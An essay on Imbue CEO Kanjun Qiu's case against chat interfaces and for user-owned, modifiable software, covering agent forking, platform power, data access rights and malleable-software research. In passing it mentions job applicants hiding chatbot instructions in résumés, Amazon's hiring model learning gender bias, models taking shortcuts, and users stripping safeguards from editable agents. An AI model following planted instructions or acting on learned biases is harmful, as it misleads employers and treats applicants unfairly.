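# Kanjun Qiu on the limits of chatbots and on software that users can reshape

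## The case against chat, 2023 to 2025

Kanjun Qiu is co-founder and chief executive of Imbue, an AI company that makes tools for building software. Since 2023 she has argued that typing messages to a chatbot is a primitive way to work with AI, and that AI should let people who do not program build and change their own software. She studied at MIT and then worked at Dropbox, the file-storage company, where she became the first chief of staff to its chief executive. Konrad and Cai's September 2023 profile in *Forbes* describes two earlier startups she ran with her co-founder, Josh Albrecht. Ember, a virtual reality hardware project, failed early. Sourceress used machine learning to find job candidates and reached millions in sales, but growth slowed and they shut it down in late 2020.

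Their next company started in 2021 as a research lab called Generally Intelligent. In September 2023 it raised $200 million at a valuation above $1 billion and became Imbue. It planned to train its own very large language models, optimised for reasoning, on roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and to build AI agents on top of them. Agents are AI systems that can take actions towards a goal, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as answer questions. Imbue had about 20 employees and no agent yet to show the public. Its stated aim was to "rekindle the dream of the personal computer".

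Qiu wants Imbue to do for agents what Xerox PARC did for computers in the 1970s, when researchers at the Californian laboratory developed tools that let people without technical training use them. She cites the lab because its work on interfaces let people use much more of what computers could do. She also wants software to be personal in the literal sense. "Hopefully in the future, I have all of my own custom software," she told VentureBeat, adding that everyone else would have their own, different software.

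### An interface copied from texting

Qiu gave her fullest statement on chat in October 2023, a month after the funding round, in the Latent Space podcast interview *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*. Asked about the best interface for agents, she called chat "very limited" because it is sequential and agents do not have to be. An agent could pursue several attempts at once or restart from its fourth step, but a chat user can act only at the bottom of a single conversation. When an agent goes wrong, Qiu has to work out how to get it back to where she wanted it to start, and she can do this only by sending another message.

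Qiu thinks chat caught on because everyone already knows how to text. She compares it to early word processors, which drew the ruled lines of a notepad on the screen because people thought of a document as a notepad. Designers call this kind of imitation skeuomorphic. Word processors have since dropped the lines, and Qiu expects chat to go the same way. She took the comparison from Linus Lee, then working on AI at the note-taking company Notion, who had appeared on the same podcast in Latent Space's *Building the AI × UX Scenius*. Lee also rejects chat in his notebook, *Linus's stream* ("Chat isn't it"), where he makes the larger claim that interfaces are the vocabulary that keeps humans and machines aligned, so designing them is part of keeping AI to human purposes.

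Qiu wants to be able to inspect an agent's state, modify it and fork it. Her examples came from Imbue's own agents, including one that wrote tests for the company's code and constantly went wrong. She wanted to see why it had produced a particular test and whether it had considered that the code called another function. Modifying an agent means editing its plan or prompt while it works, or changing an earlier step in its reasoning to see what it concludes instead, which reveals its assumptions. Forking an agent means copying it partway through a task, with everything it has done so far, and letting the copies develop separately. One copy might pursue the goal while another explores, and Qiu told Latent Space that she couldn't fork herself to do both.

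Qiu's complaint about interfaces rested on one about reliability. Programmers call a layer that hides the workings beneath it an abstraction. Someone can sort a column in a spreadsheet, for example, without knowing how the sorting works. An abstraction leaks when the user has to think about the hidden part after all. Qiu argued that text from a language model leaks badly because the model picks its words partly at random, so the same instruction can succeed once and fail the next time. "I cannot depend on it," she said, and that makes it hard to build anything on top of it. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it finishes a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Qiu compared this to the analog computers of the 1930s, in which errors compounded, before digital machines added a layer that corrected them.

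Qiu hoped to build a way of programming in ordinary language on top of a sound layer. People once programmed computers by writing directly to the machine's registers. Assembly language, and then languages further from the hardware, each let more people write software. With agents, the person says what the computer should do and the agent writes the code. Qiu described the interfaces Imbue was building as IDEs for this kind of programming. An IDE is an application in which a programmer writes, runs and fixes a program. The rest of her argument depends on this idea. If an instruction to an agent is a program, people will want to reopen it, change one line, run it again and keep two versions, and a chat transcript is poorly suited to this.

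### Delegation, grooves and useless questions

Qiu returned to the subject in March 2024, on stage at Nvidia's GTC conference with Bryan Catanzaro, the company's vice president of applied deep learning research. According to Nvidia's *AI's New Frontier*, she doubted that a magical assistant who knows everything about you is the right model, because delegation is hard. Even with a human helper, she has to think carefully about how to present a task so that the person does it correctly. Catanzaro said he could not get his digital assistant to find his next meeting, a task full of ambiguities that a human assistant resolves without noticing. Qiu preferred to picture a person telling the computer what to do, with the agent as "a middle layer". She called the chat interfaces that most agents had "very restrictive".

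By November 2025 Qiu had used these tools long enough to have more specific complaints. On 14 November her podcast, *Generally Intelligent*, released a conversation with Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at Notion who works on software that users can reshape. In Imbue's transcript, *Malleable software and human agency*, she recalls a month of writing with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. Ideas came easily and her writer's block went away. But when she returned to the piece after a week's break, she found it was "not me at all" and rewrote all of it without AI. She thinks people are tempted to settle for a model's most likely outputs and then find it hard to move away from them. She calls this a groove. Long debugging sessions create another kind of groove, because the debugging accumulates in the context, the text that the model reads before each reply, and crowds out the original task.

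Litt's version is more emotional. When an agent hands him a complete but bad design, he loses his excitement and will never know what he would have made himself.

Qiu is just as impatient with clarifying questions. Research tools ask her several before they begin, and she answers "yes to all". She calls them useless because she finds out what she wants by seeing a result and disliking part of it. Litt suggested that an agent asked for a to-do app could first work out how such apps differ, build a hundred of them, including a few unusual ones, and start the conversation by showing some. He also thought agents should put far more effort into presenting their work for review. Qiu agreed, and finds it "really weird" that models dump text on the user where a slide show might work.

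### One to-do app, built twice

Suppose a teacher wants a to-do app and uses a coding agent, an AI agent that writes, changes and tests software. In a single chat, the work might go like this.

1. She describes her week, which tasks repeat and which ones come from parents, and asks for an app.
2. The agent builds one with priorities, tags, a calendar and four menus.
3. She asks for something simpler, and it hides two of the menus.
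4. Her tasks vanish when she reloads the page. Nine messages of debugging follow before the agent fixes the bug.
5. She now sees that she needed one short list for today. She says so, and the agent squeezes a "today" panel into the existing screen.

By step 5 the model reads the calendar design, the complaints and the debugging before every reply. She can tell it to ignore all that, but the text stays in the conversation. If she opens a new chat, she has to explain her week again. Restoring an earlier copy of the code solves at most half the problem, because the conversation still contains the old design.

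The teacher could instead use Sculptor, Imbue's app for running coding agents in parallel. According to Imbue's *Forking*, when a user forks an agent, Sculptor creates a new agent, clones the code and its history into a separate branch, and gives the copy its own container, an isolated environment where it cannot change the original's files. Qiu told Litt that the snapshot includes all of the agent's context. The teacher can therefore fork three times after step 1, when the agent has been told about her week but has built nothing. She asks one copy for a single list, another for a calendar and the third for cards she can drag around. She runs each version on her own computer, merges the list into her project and deletes the other two. If the calendar version took nine messages to debug, those messages are not in the list version's context.

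The timing of a fork matters more than Qiu's account suggests. She spoke of going back to where you started, but the documentation describes a fork from the agent's current state. A fork at step 5 would copy the calendar, the complaints and the debugging, so the new agent would be in the same groove. The teacher has to fork before the trouble starts or keep an untouched early copy, which means planning ahead when she knows least about what she wants.

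Forks also demand attention. Litt once spent a day switching between agents on two projects, doubted that he had done great work on either, and concluded that his own mental bandwidth was the limit. Qiu advises against running two creative projects at once for the same reason. She conceded that Imbue had struggled to show at a glance where each fork was heading, because code doesn't have a look as a sketch does.

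### How much of the trouble is chat's

When Qiu called chat primitive, the agents behind it barely functioned. "The agents don't work," she told Latent Space, apart from ones that did very small jobs such as changing the colour of a button. Much of her frustration in 2023 therefore came from the models, which have since improved enormously. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed usage of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. That figure includes tasks Codex may have done incorrectly, and most of the research team work for OpenAI. Still, people do not keep handing a day's work to something they cannot depend on at all. The abstraction leaks much less than it did, and better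 models probably deserve more of the credit than better interfaces.

The slabs of text and the clarifying questions also depend on how companies train and package their models, and a chat window can display a chart. Imbue's later practice partly conflicts with Qiu's remark about questions. The project page for Imbue's *Sculptor* lists a command that writes a specification through guided questions before any code exists, and another that interviews the user about a bug before fixing it. It also lists one that produces several mock-ups of a feature side by side, which is close to what she and Litt were asking for. Asking questions and showing mock-ups both make sense, because a user can report what she clicked before a crash but learns which of two layouts she prefers by looking at them.

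In a chat, the work has no fixed place that both the user and the model can refer to. This fault comes from chat itself, so better models do not fix it. In *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, Wattenberger asked ChatGPT to improve a paragraph from Thoreau's *Walden* and then to make the language more active. She had to scroll between the versions and compare them line by line to find out what had changed.

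Jacob Lauritzen, chief technology officer of Legora, which sells an AI workspace to law firms, described the same fault on a larger scale in AI Engineer's *Agents need more than a chat* (2026). An agent spends thirty minutes drafting a contract, and clause three looks wrong. The user asks for a correction, receives a whole new contract, and has to reread all of it to see whether clause four changed as well. On longer jobs an agent may have fifty questions, and a chat puts them in one stream, far from the clauses they concern. Lauritzen proposes a shared document in which the user highlights clause three and the agent changes only that, or a table that flags the contracts a lawyer needs to review. He has a product to sell, but anyone can reproduce the contract problem in an afternoon. The problem also gets worse as agents improve, because people give them longer and more important work and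 then have more to check. Litt expects to spend most of his time reviewing for this reason.

Chat is more useful than the comparison with ruled lines suggests. The lines on an early word processor had no function, so nobody missed them, but a text box lets people make any request without learning menus. Simon Last, a co-founder of Notion and an investor in Imbue, says in Every's *How Notion Cofounder Simon Last Builds AI for Millions of Users* that some version of chat is probably here to stay because it is so intuitive, although most people facing the empty box do not know what to type. Litt grants that language is "really good" for telling an agent what to do, and criticizes only what the agent sends back.

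Qiu's own experience supports this too. When she couldn't find out how to send a plain-text email in Mailchimp, a marketing service, she wished for a chat box that would find the function and open the right screen. Her idea of programming in natural language also needs a chat box. Her claim that "chat is primitive" therefore holds up only in a narrower form, that language is a fine way to give instructions but a transcript is a bad place to keep the work. Lauritzen reaches much the same conclusion, with chat as the input and a document or table as the workspace.

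### Chat and agents in 2026

In September 2025, while Qiu was still complaining about the difficulty of going back in a chat, OpenAI let ChatGPT users branch a conversation from any message, as Ars Technica reported in *ChatGPT's new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025). The new thread carries the history up to that point, and the original stays intact. The single line of conversation was evidently a limit of the 2023 products, and designers could remove it without giving up chat. Branching is harder with an agent because its files have to be restored along with the conversation. In Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, users can fork from any message in the editor but only from the latest one in the newer agents window, which is little help to someone who notices a groove late. CopperHarry expressed disappointment with this limit in *"Fork Chat" support for Cursor Agents (New UI)*,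 a request on the company's forum.

Heavy users now commonly run several agents at once. OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex in early 2026 that manages multiple agents independently, and by June about a fifth of Codex users were not developers, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of users manage three or more Codex agents concurrently at least once a week. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use, but adoption elsewhere is lower and more uneven.

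Most people, though, still use chat. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that at its developer day in September 2026, OpenAI announced more than 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT and more than 35 million of Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for research and office tasks. That is about three agent users for every hundred ChatGPT users. The two groups are hard to separate because OpenAI now offers both agents inside ChatGPT, alongside ordinary chat. In July, 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained that users could not tell which of the two agents to open and that OpenAI had not explained whom it counted as active.

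Chat has lasted partly because of what people ask for. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reported that practical advice made up 28.1% of ChatGPT requests and help with code only 4.6%, though some of the coding may have moved to Codex. Someone who wants to know how to get wine out of a carpet doesn't need software they can reshape. Qiu's criticism applies when a person asks AI to make something and then has to live with the result. Few ChatGPT users do this so far, but she would like everyone to be able to.

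## The argument about power and control, 2025

A better interface makes an agent easier to steer, but the company that runs the agent can still decide what it recommends, what it remembers and what it refuses to do. Qiu came to worry about this gradually. In August 2024 she was still focused on fitting tools to their users. According to Imbue's *Reinventing AI agents*, she told the podcast Gradient Dissent that people feel empowered when they know how to customise a tool and make it their own. In January 2025 she talked with the writer Robert Wright, who titled one chapter of *Human Agency vs "Agentic" AI* (2025) "The road to AI serfdom".

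In February, Qiu told Rana el Kaliouby, the host of Masters of Scale's *The future of AI is human-centered*, that she feared the owners of very large AI systems would by default keep gaining power while everyone else rented from them. She said she didn't want everybody to get an AI assistant, because an assistant is "somebody else's thing". She feels power over her home because she can put what she likes in it and rebuild parts of it, and she wants the same power over her computer.

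### The essay of May 2025

Qiu (2025), in *Empowering humans in the age of AI*, turned this fear into an argument. Imbue published the essay in May 2025 and last revised it in April 2026. Its reasoning goes like this:

1. AI makes software much more powerful.
2. By default, that power goes to whoever can build and own the software.
3. The maker of an agent controls how it makes decisions about its user's life, and may want something the user doesn't. An agent built for profit might push sponsored products, gather data to sell, or play on people's emotions to keep them engaged.
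4. Social media feeds already treat people this way. Agents that automate people's tasks under a company's central control would do the same to more of their lives.
5. People therefore need to be able to create, change and control their own AI tools.

Imbue had at first expected the opposite, that agents which automate computer tasks would spread power on their own. Qiu gave up this view for two reasons. The first, she told Masters of Scale, was that people struggled to use a general agent because they did not know what they could trust it to do. The second was that the agent's maker would gain the kind of power over people that platforms already have. So Imbue turned to agents as a way for people to write programs. Qiu herself wants, among other things, an agent that follows local ballot measures and an app that protects her grandmother from scam calls in Chinese.

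*From lawless spaces to true liberty* is an August 2025 Imbue podcast conversation between Qiu and Matt Boulos, the company's head of policy. Qiu argues that governments treat people well partly because they need their taxes, and that states that live on oil or gas have less reason to. If AI makes workers less valuable, they could lose political influence along with their wages. She also adopts Boulos's idea of resistibility, meaning how well people can resist rules that do not serve them. The American civil rights movement could break unjust laws and get them changed, but someone who dislikes a news algorithm can do very little about it.

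When Qiu talks about software that users can modify, she often hears that people don't want to modify it. She told Boulos that modifying software is only a means, and that the core idea is "software should not control me, ever".

### ChatGPT as a walled garden

In October 2025 OpenAI announced apps that run inside ChatGPT. The first included Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow. Qiu discussed them that week on Decoder, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. In the transcript, Imbue's *Closed vs. open AI ecosystems* (2025), she compares ChatGPT to iOS, Apple's phone system, because people would reach other companies' services through one company's interface. She expects the decline that the writer Cory Doctorow calls enshittification, in which a platform serves its users well until they cannot leave, and after that they are at its mercy.

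Qiu accepted that new tools such as OpenAI's kit for building agents empower people by letting them do things they couldn't do before. But the tools don't give people control, because the agents run on OpenAI's servers under OpenAI's rules, and the builders pay OpenAI for access. Her own example of lost control was, she admitted, a small one. When Imbue tried to register Sculptor with Apple's App Store, Apple banned the company, and Imbue needed several days and some contacts inside Apple to reverse the ban.

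She also calls social media feeds the first AI agent, and a "runaway" one. A feed selects what people see without giving a reason, and they can influence it only by voting posts up or down. She says that if she had to detox from her sofa, she would get a different one. She wants software to be explainable to the people it affects and controllable by them. A doctor could then change a medical record system while using it, and the people who made it would still get paid under Common Source, Imbue's proposed licence.

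A feed that holds someone's attention for three hours has escaped the user's control, but it is doing what the platform built it to do, so "runaway" is a misleading word for it. Qiu's complaint is that the platform controls the feed when the user should.

### How far the comparison with feeds holds

Most people would agree that AI makes software more powerful, but it is less certain that a few people or companies will control that power. Qiu's favourite precedent shows that either outcome is possible. In the 1960s people expected to share time on central supercomputers, but the inventions of Xerox PARC then led to the personal computer. El Kaliouby opened the February episode with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a strong open model and said it had cost a fraction of the usual amount to train. She concluded that smaller companies could now break through. If good models keep getting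 cheaper, owning one will give a company less power over other people.

Qiu's argument about platforms is stronger. She told Boulos that however cheap software becomes, she cannot move to another social network and still reach all her friends.

Unlike a social network, though, an agent doesn't keep people by having their friends on it. A subscriber who dislikes an agent's advice can switch to a rival the same afternoon, unless the old agent holds years of her correspondence. Feeds also make money from advertising, so their owners earn more when people spend longer on them, whereas heavy use of an agent raises costs for a company that charges a flat fee. How closely agents repeat the history of feeds will depend on who pays for them and how hard they are to leave. Apps inside ChatGPT do make leaving harder, because its users attract businesses, whose apps give users a reason to stay. But the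 only agents Qiu accuses in her essay of exploiting people today are the recommendation algorithms behind the feeds. She writes only about what agents that carry out tasks for people "might" do.

Her conclusion that people must control their own tools is the biggest leap in her argument. Stockbrokers have conflicts of interest too, and the usual remedy is a legal duty to the client, not teaching every client to trade. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, to find problems with AI agents and then ask how computer science can solve them. A company could run an agent centrally and still owe the user loyalty, a possibility Qiu does not discuss in the essay. She even told Masters of Scale that many people will probably just use software that others make for them, "and that's okay".

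Qiu's best answer is that not everyone has to build software. She argues that if people can switch to a feed of their own, platforms have to serve everyone better to keep them, so the threat of leaving also protects people who never write code. But users can't credibly threaten to leave if a platform can keep their data and shut out their software, and many platforms can.

### A right of access

Qiu wants the law to let people get their own data out of companies' systems, so that the agents they build can be as powerful as the companies' agents. Qiu also wants it to protect people from other parties' agents that try to addict them, distort their beliefs or steer what they buy.

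Boulos has worked out the first of these in most detail. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) proposes that people have a right of access to their data and to the systems they depend on. Under this right, a platform could not refuse someone access to her own account because of the tool she uses to reach it. On Imbue's podcast, he compared the present situation to a supermarket that won't sell bananas to a friend you have sent to buy them.

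Boulos describes a "loyal" agent that would filter its user's feed as she prefers, or search for flights across airlines whose pricing algorithms try to make her spend as much as possible. Platforms can use their terms of service to keep such agents out. According to Boulos, Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, stopped companies such as the search firm Glean from using Slack data, while it negotiated its own access to other platforms. In *What Does Agentic AI Mean for Interoperability, User Freedom, and Privacy?* (2025), an American Enterprise Institute interview, he doubted that platforms would open up without regulation, because they have no incentive to.

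He argues that existing law fits the problem badly. Antitrust law corrects the abuses of a monopoly, but here a whole industry refuses access. Discrimination law hardly applies when everyone gets the same refusal. He looks more favourably on the ACCESS Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate that would make large platforms build interfaces for third-party agents. An agent could use these interfaces to examine the personal data a platform holds and perhaps remove it. Some states have also acted, including Utah, which has passed a digital choice law with support from the advocacy group behind Project Liberty's *Is AI working for you (or are you working for it)?*.

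Boulos recalls that the ACCESS Act began as a response to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that obtained data on millions of Facebook users for political advertising. That case also shows the danger of easy access. The data came through an outside app that some users had let into their accounts, and the app also collected their friends' data. Qiu's home-made feed has the same problem on a small scale, since most of what it reads belongs to other people. Boulos also sees a privacy risk in agents. He told AEI that people will tell useful agents more and more about themselves. He thinks this probably leads towards something like WeChat, the Chinese app that handles much of its users' lives under state surveillance, even if no single company runs all the agents.

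A right of access would also help large AI companies, including OpenAI, which Qiu accuses of building a walled garden. If Amazon had to allow any tool a customer chose, OpenAI's ChatGPT would be among the first to gain access.

Some of those companies are now Imbue's allies in Washington. In October 2025 Imbue joined Anthropic, Intuit and four other companies in launching the Agentic Futures Initiative. Albergotti reported in *AI agents are getting a lobby group in DC* (2025) that the lobbying firm Aquia Group was organising it. Boulos told Albergotti he hoped agents would develop common protocols, as the early web did, so that companies of any size could build on them. In November Boulos announced Imbue's membership in *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents* (2025) and argued that people need open agents if they are to control the technologies that shape their lives. The announcement promises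 clear and practical policy but doesn't name a law that the group wants.

### Owning an agent and trusting it

A user who gets her data out and builds her own feed owns the code. But she needs a language model to read and rank the posts, and she will probably rent it from OpenAI, Anthropic or a competitor. By the test that Qiu applied to OpenAI's kit, she is still under another company's control, because the model runs on that company's servers, under its rules, for a fee. Imbue rents models in much the same way, and in April 2026 it published posts about running hundreds of Anthropic's Claude agents in parallel.

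She is still freer than someone who builds inside ChatGPT, because she can connect her code to another company's model and keep the rest. She could also run an open model on her own computer, where nobody could cut her off, but she would have to accept a weaker model or buy expensive hardware. Qiu told Masters of Scale that it feels "a little bit weird" that everyone's writing goes into models that are not collectively owned. But she does not explain, there or in the essay, how people who control their software would gain control of the model it depends on.

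Owning an agent also gives people less reason to trust it than Qiu sometimes implies. An agent's loyalty, meaning whose interests it is set up to serve, is different from a model's alignment, meaning whether it does what its user intends. Owning an agent gets rid of an operator who wants to sell you things, but the model may still misunderstand you, take a shortcut, or have learned something in training that nobody wanted. Qiu conflated the two ideas in early 2026, when she told an audience at Imbue that the company wants more people to have agents that are "fully aligned to them", that express their values and that they own.

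A counterexample came up in her Decoder interview. The host, Hayden Field, recalled a tool for vetting job applicants that Amazon had trained on ten years of résumés. The tool learned to prefer men and penalised résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon was both owner and user, so there was no outside operator with other interests. Qiu doubted that anyone there had meant to discriminate, and said they "couldn't see it very well". Amazon eventually scrapped the tool. If Amazon's engineers can miss what their company's own system has learned, someone who edits an agent's instructions at home can too.

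Imbue has partial answers. Qiu told Masters of Scale that the company researches ways to verify code, so that users can trust it without reading it. She suggested on Decoder that people could use AI to monitor decisions for bias, and Boulos mentioned research to make neural networks understandable in the November announcement. All of this would help just as much with an agent that OpenAI runs, so it gives users no particular reason to own one.

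Boulos thinks people worry too much about AI acting on its own. He told Qiu that the AI safety community had done "a great disservice" by talking so much about runaway systems, which he called an "incredibly low probability event". He argued that companies build autonomous systems to serve an owner's purpose, and his gravest example was the use of AI to choose targets in war. He is right that a system can do terrible harm while working exactly as its owner wishes. But an owner can also fail to build the intended purpose into the model, as happened with Amazon's tool, which was not a runaway system.

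### Decisions that belong to someone else

People can't edit much of the software that affects them. In the week of the Decoder interview, the *New York Times* reported that job applicants were hiding instructions to chatbots in their résumés, hoping that employers' screening systems would follow them. Qiu said she needs to know how such decisions are made and to be able to change them. That is a sensible thing to ask of a feed, but it can't be meant literally in hiring, because applicants who could edit the screening system would all rank themselves first.

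Qiu partly accepts this. A rejected applicant can appeal to a human recruiter, she said, but has no recourse against an algorithm, and existing laws only partly cover algorithms. Imbue calls such areas "lawless spaces". In August she had distinguished the AI model Boulos uses to count his calories, which he controls and which serves him, from a weapons system, which one person controls and uses against another. Boulos can change his calorie counter whenever he likes, but to contest a decision by an employer or a lender he needs a reason for the decision, a way to appeal, and a law that requires someone to hear the appeal.

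Boulos describes a lender whose algorithm keeps rewriting its own rules and refuses people partly as an experiment. A borrower might never learn that she was part of it. His article on access rights includes a right of access but no right to an explanation or an appeal, although Qiu's principle seems to require one.

Qiu also hopes to make hiring fairer by giving applicants their own agents. She thinks automated video interviews are unfair because they save time for the company but not for the applicant. But she also called the contest over résumés a war of attrition that no one is winning, and better agents on both sides would probably prolong it.

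### Misuse, and who profits

Scammers would get better tools as well. The grandmother in Qiu's essay needs a filter because other people can already automate calls to her, and anyone who can edit an agent can remove its safeguards. User-run agents can also spread fast. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how a developer told his agent, which ran on software called OpenClaw, to build Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Within a week, more than 1.5 million agents had registered, too many for anyone to check what each one's owner had told it to do.

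Qiu came closest to a reply in August 2025, when she listed the empowerment of bad actors as the first of four problems with AI. She counted terrorists, authoritarian governments and AI systems that take over as bad actors, and proposed two kinds of remedy. Society can keep power from dangerous actors through measures such as safety research and laws that make companies check who their customers are. It can also make attacks less harmful, with better surveillance of biological materials or a universal antiviral drug. She then moved on because she thinks people already discuss this problem a great deal.

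Defences against attack fit Qiu's programme well, since an antiviral works no matter who runs the agent. Customer checks fit it badly because they rely on a company hosting the model. The company can refuse a request for help with a pathogen and close the account, but someone running an open model at home has no account to close and can remove the refusals. Many of the safeguards therefore depend on the same hosted models that limit users' control. Qiu wants people to depend less on central platforms, but she does not say how much of that protection she would give up.

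Imbue stands to gain if people accept her conclusion. It makes tools for building software, so it would have many potential customers if everyone needed to build their own, and access rights would open larger companies' platforms to startups like it. Boulos acknowledged this when he warned listeners about the rosy stories that AI investors tell, saying "we're a company, we're in this game". Albrecht wrote on Imbue's Substack in January 2026 that the company is about much more than making a product and money. In the same post he recalled the worry a year earlier about whether anyone would use what it made.

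Not all of Imbue's financial ties favour its argument. After its 2023 round, Imbue raised a further $12 million, part of it from the Alexa Fund, Amazon's venture capital arm, and Boulos has since criticised Amazon in print for blocking AI tools. Imbue's commercial interest matters most where Qiu moves from the danger of disloyal agents to the need for people to make their own. A legal duty of loyalty might remove much of that danger without anyone needing to build software, which would leave Imbue with less to sell.

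## What software needs before its users can change it

A right of access would let people get their data out of a program, but it wouldn't make the program any easier to change. In Imbue's transcript of the Decoder interview, Qiu gives the example of a medical record system full of fields that don't suit the doctor who has to fill them in, and says many doctors burn out over this. Her term for changing software while using it is modifying at the point of use.

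Ink & Switch, an independent research lab where Litt worked before he joined Notion, had been building prototypes of such software for years. In June 2025, four months before the Decoder interview, *Malleable software* (Litt, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) said that adaptation should happen "at the point of use". It called for software that "anyone can adapt" to their needs "with minimal friction". Reducing that friction is the hard part. Anyone can already adapt open-source software in principle, but even a skilled programmer who wants to change the colour of a button must first set up a development environment and get to know the code.

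Litt and his co-authors also use doctors as an example. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande found that doctors used to skip irrelevant fields on paper forms, but software now makes them fill those fields in. One neurosurgeon he describes got around this by working with an IT analyst to build a faster interface for the department's office visits. Litt and his co-authors consider this an exception, because most software comes without tools that let its users edit it.

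### Spreadsheets, HyperCard and the gentle slope

Spreadsheets are the most successful example of end-user programming, in which people who aren't professional programmers write programs for their own use. A spreadsheet always opens in its own editor, so someone who receives a budget can read it, change a number, and later try changing a formula, without installing anything. Litt and colleagues think the scrappy look of spreadsheets helps too, because people feel safer changing something that isn't polished.

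HyperCard, a Mac program from the 1980s for making stacks of linked cards, had five levels. At level 1 people could only read. Levels 2 and 3 let them edit text and pictures, level 4 let them add buttons and links, and level 5 gave them a full programming language. Litt told Qiu that limits like these can make people more creative, because they know they won't break anything by accident.

The essay takes its general principle from a 1990 paper by Allan MacLean and his collaborators at EuroPARC, Xerox's research lab in England. They wanted software to have a gentle slope, on which a user gains a bit more power over a program each time she learns a little more. Most programs have a cliff instead. A user can change the settings, which cover only what the developers thought of, or install a plugin if the developers allow plugins, but to go further she has to learn to program.

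AI makes the cliff much easier to climb, but Litt and his co-authors argue that it isn't enough. They compare a coding assistant in today's software to a talented sous chef in a food court, who can't help much because customers have to order from a menu. Tools that build an app from a prompt usually build a separate one, but the doctor needs changes to the hospital's existing system, which holds her patients' records.

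Matuschak (2026), who designs and programs tools for reading and writing, described much the same limit nine months later in *Apps and programming*, a talk at MIT. He saw non-programmers using coding agents to make dashboards, automations and toys, mostly peripheral to their real work. He knew of no filmmakers using agents to reshape the editing software they spend thousands of hours using.

### What the doctor would need

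Suppose Qiu's doctor runs a skin clinic in a large hospital and wants to make two changes to the record system. It requires a smoking history at every visit, and she wants to drop that requirement for ten-minute mole checks. It also allows only one responsible doctor per patient, and she wants it to allow two because she shares many patients with a surgeon.

She needs the source code for both. Qiu told Litt that malleable software probably has to be open source, or at least come with its source code, and he agreed. A browser extension could hide the smoking question without the code, but extensions change only the page on the user's screen. If the hospital's server rejects forms with a blank smoking field, hiding the question won't help her.

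She also needs an editor that is already open. Litt says in Imbue's transcript that when he notices something he wants to change, he may have five minutes to do it but not an hour. So the editor has to come with the program, as it does with a spreadsheet, and an AI has to write the code. Levels like HyperCard's would make this less alarming in a hospital, because any doctor could rearrange a form but only a few people could change the code that calculates doses.

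Litt and his colleagues at Ink & Switch built Patchwork to find out what working this way is like. It started as a shared document editor, but it stores the code of its tools the same way it stores documents, so people can edit and share both. *Malleable software* was written in Patchwork. When the essay grew too long, one co-author used AI to make a tool that counted the words in each section, which took a few minutes in the middle of a writing session. When another co-author wanted the tool too, he sent them a link. The group also built a tool for tracking feedback requests, which they hardly used and could easily remove.

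The word counter shows how quickly a small tool can spread through a group that wants it. But its users worked at a software research lab, its author wrote it in a programmer's desktop editor, and it only reads a document, so a miscount harms nobody.

Live editing also means that if the doctor changes the form while a colleague is filling it in, she may break it for him. Ink & Switch had this problem with Farm, an earlier prototype. Programmers avoid it with version control, which keeps parallel copies of a project, called branches, and merges them when the work is ready. Git, the usual version control system, is hard to learn, and Ink & Switch (2024) judged most existing tools either too complicated for ordinary computer users or too basic. "We need Git for normal people," Litt told Qiu. With such a tool, the doctor could try her form on a branch with invented patients, show a colleague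 her changes, and merge the branch once they both liked it. In mid-2025 Patchwork could branch a tool, but it couldn't yet run two branches of it side by side.

Litt thinks version control matters just as much for reviewing an agent's work. He suspects that coding agents became popular partly because programmers already had a routine for checking each other's changes.

Software for patient records also has to control who can open them. The essay lists privacy and security among the big challenges it mostly leaves out. In November 2025, Ink & Switch's *Dispatch* reported that the lab was adding access control to GAIOS, a platform derived from Patchwork for a British government research programme on safe AI. The software that synchronises the lab's documents originally had no way to check who was allowed to see them. A hospital needs that check for its records, although a research group can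 manage without it for its essays.

### Two doctors in a field made for one

The rest of the hospital still uses the old form, so both versions have to read the same records. In 2020 the lab Ink & Switch built a prototype for this problem, *Cambria*, a software layer that translates data between formats on demand using two-way rules called lenses. If the skin clinic renames "smoking history" as "tobacco use", a lens changes the label whenever a record passes from one version to the other. Each department keeps writing in its own format, and nobody has to convert the whole database.

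The second doctor is harder to translate. The lens can easily turn one name into a list with a single entry, but when it turns a list of two names back into one, it has to keep only one of them, and the other departments don't see the name it drops. Litt described the same problem with to-do lists. If one app lets several people share a task and another allows only one person per task, a user of the second app may not realise that somebody else is already doing the work.

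Qiu suggested storing every name and letting each app decide which to show. Litt replied that the user of the simpler app still couldn't see the missing people. An AI might change that app to show them, if its user doesn't mind. But he thinks people who work together have to compromise at some point, because software "can't let us be infinitely individualistic". In the hospital, a hidden name could lead two doctors to prescribe for the same patient without knowing it. No lens can prevent this, so the doctor would have to persuade the other departments to make room for a second name.

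Cambria remained a prototype. In 2025, Litt and colleagues still found live translation promising, but they had tested it only a little and had no version ready for everyday use.

### The vendor's next update

Once the clinic has changed its copy of the program, it has to maintain that separate version, called a fork. The vendor will keep releasing updates, including some the doctor badly wants, such as a corrected warning about two drugs. Each update may conflict with her changes. Litt said that some companies employ teams of engineers just to keep their forks up to date.

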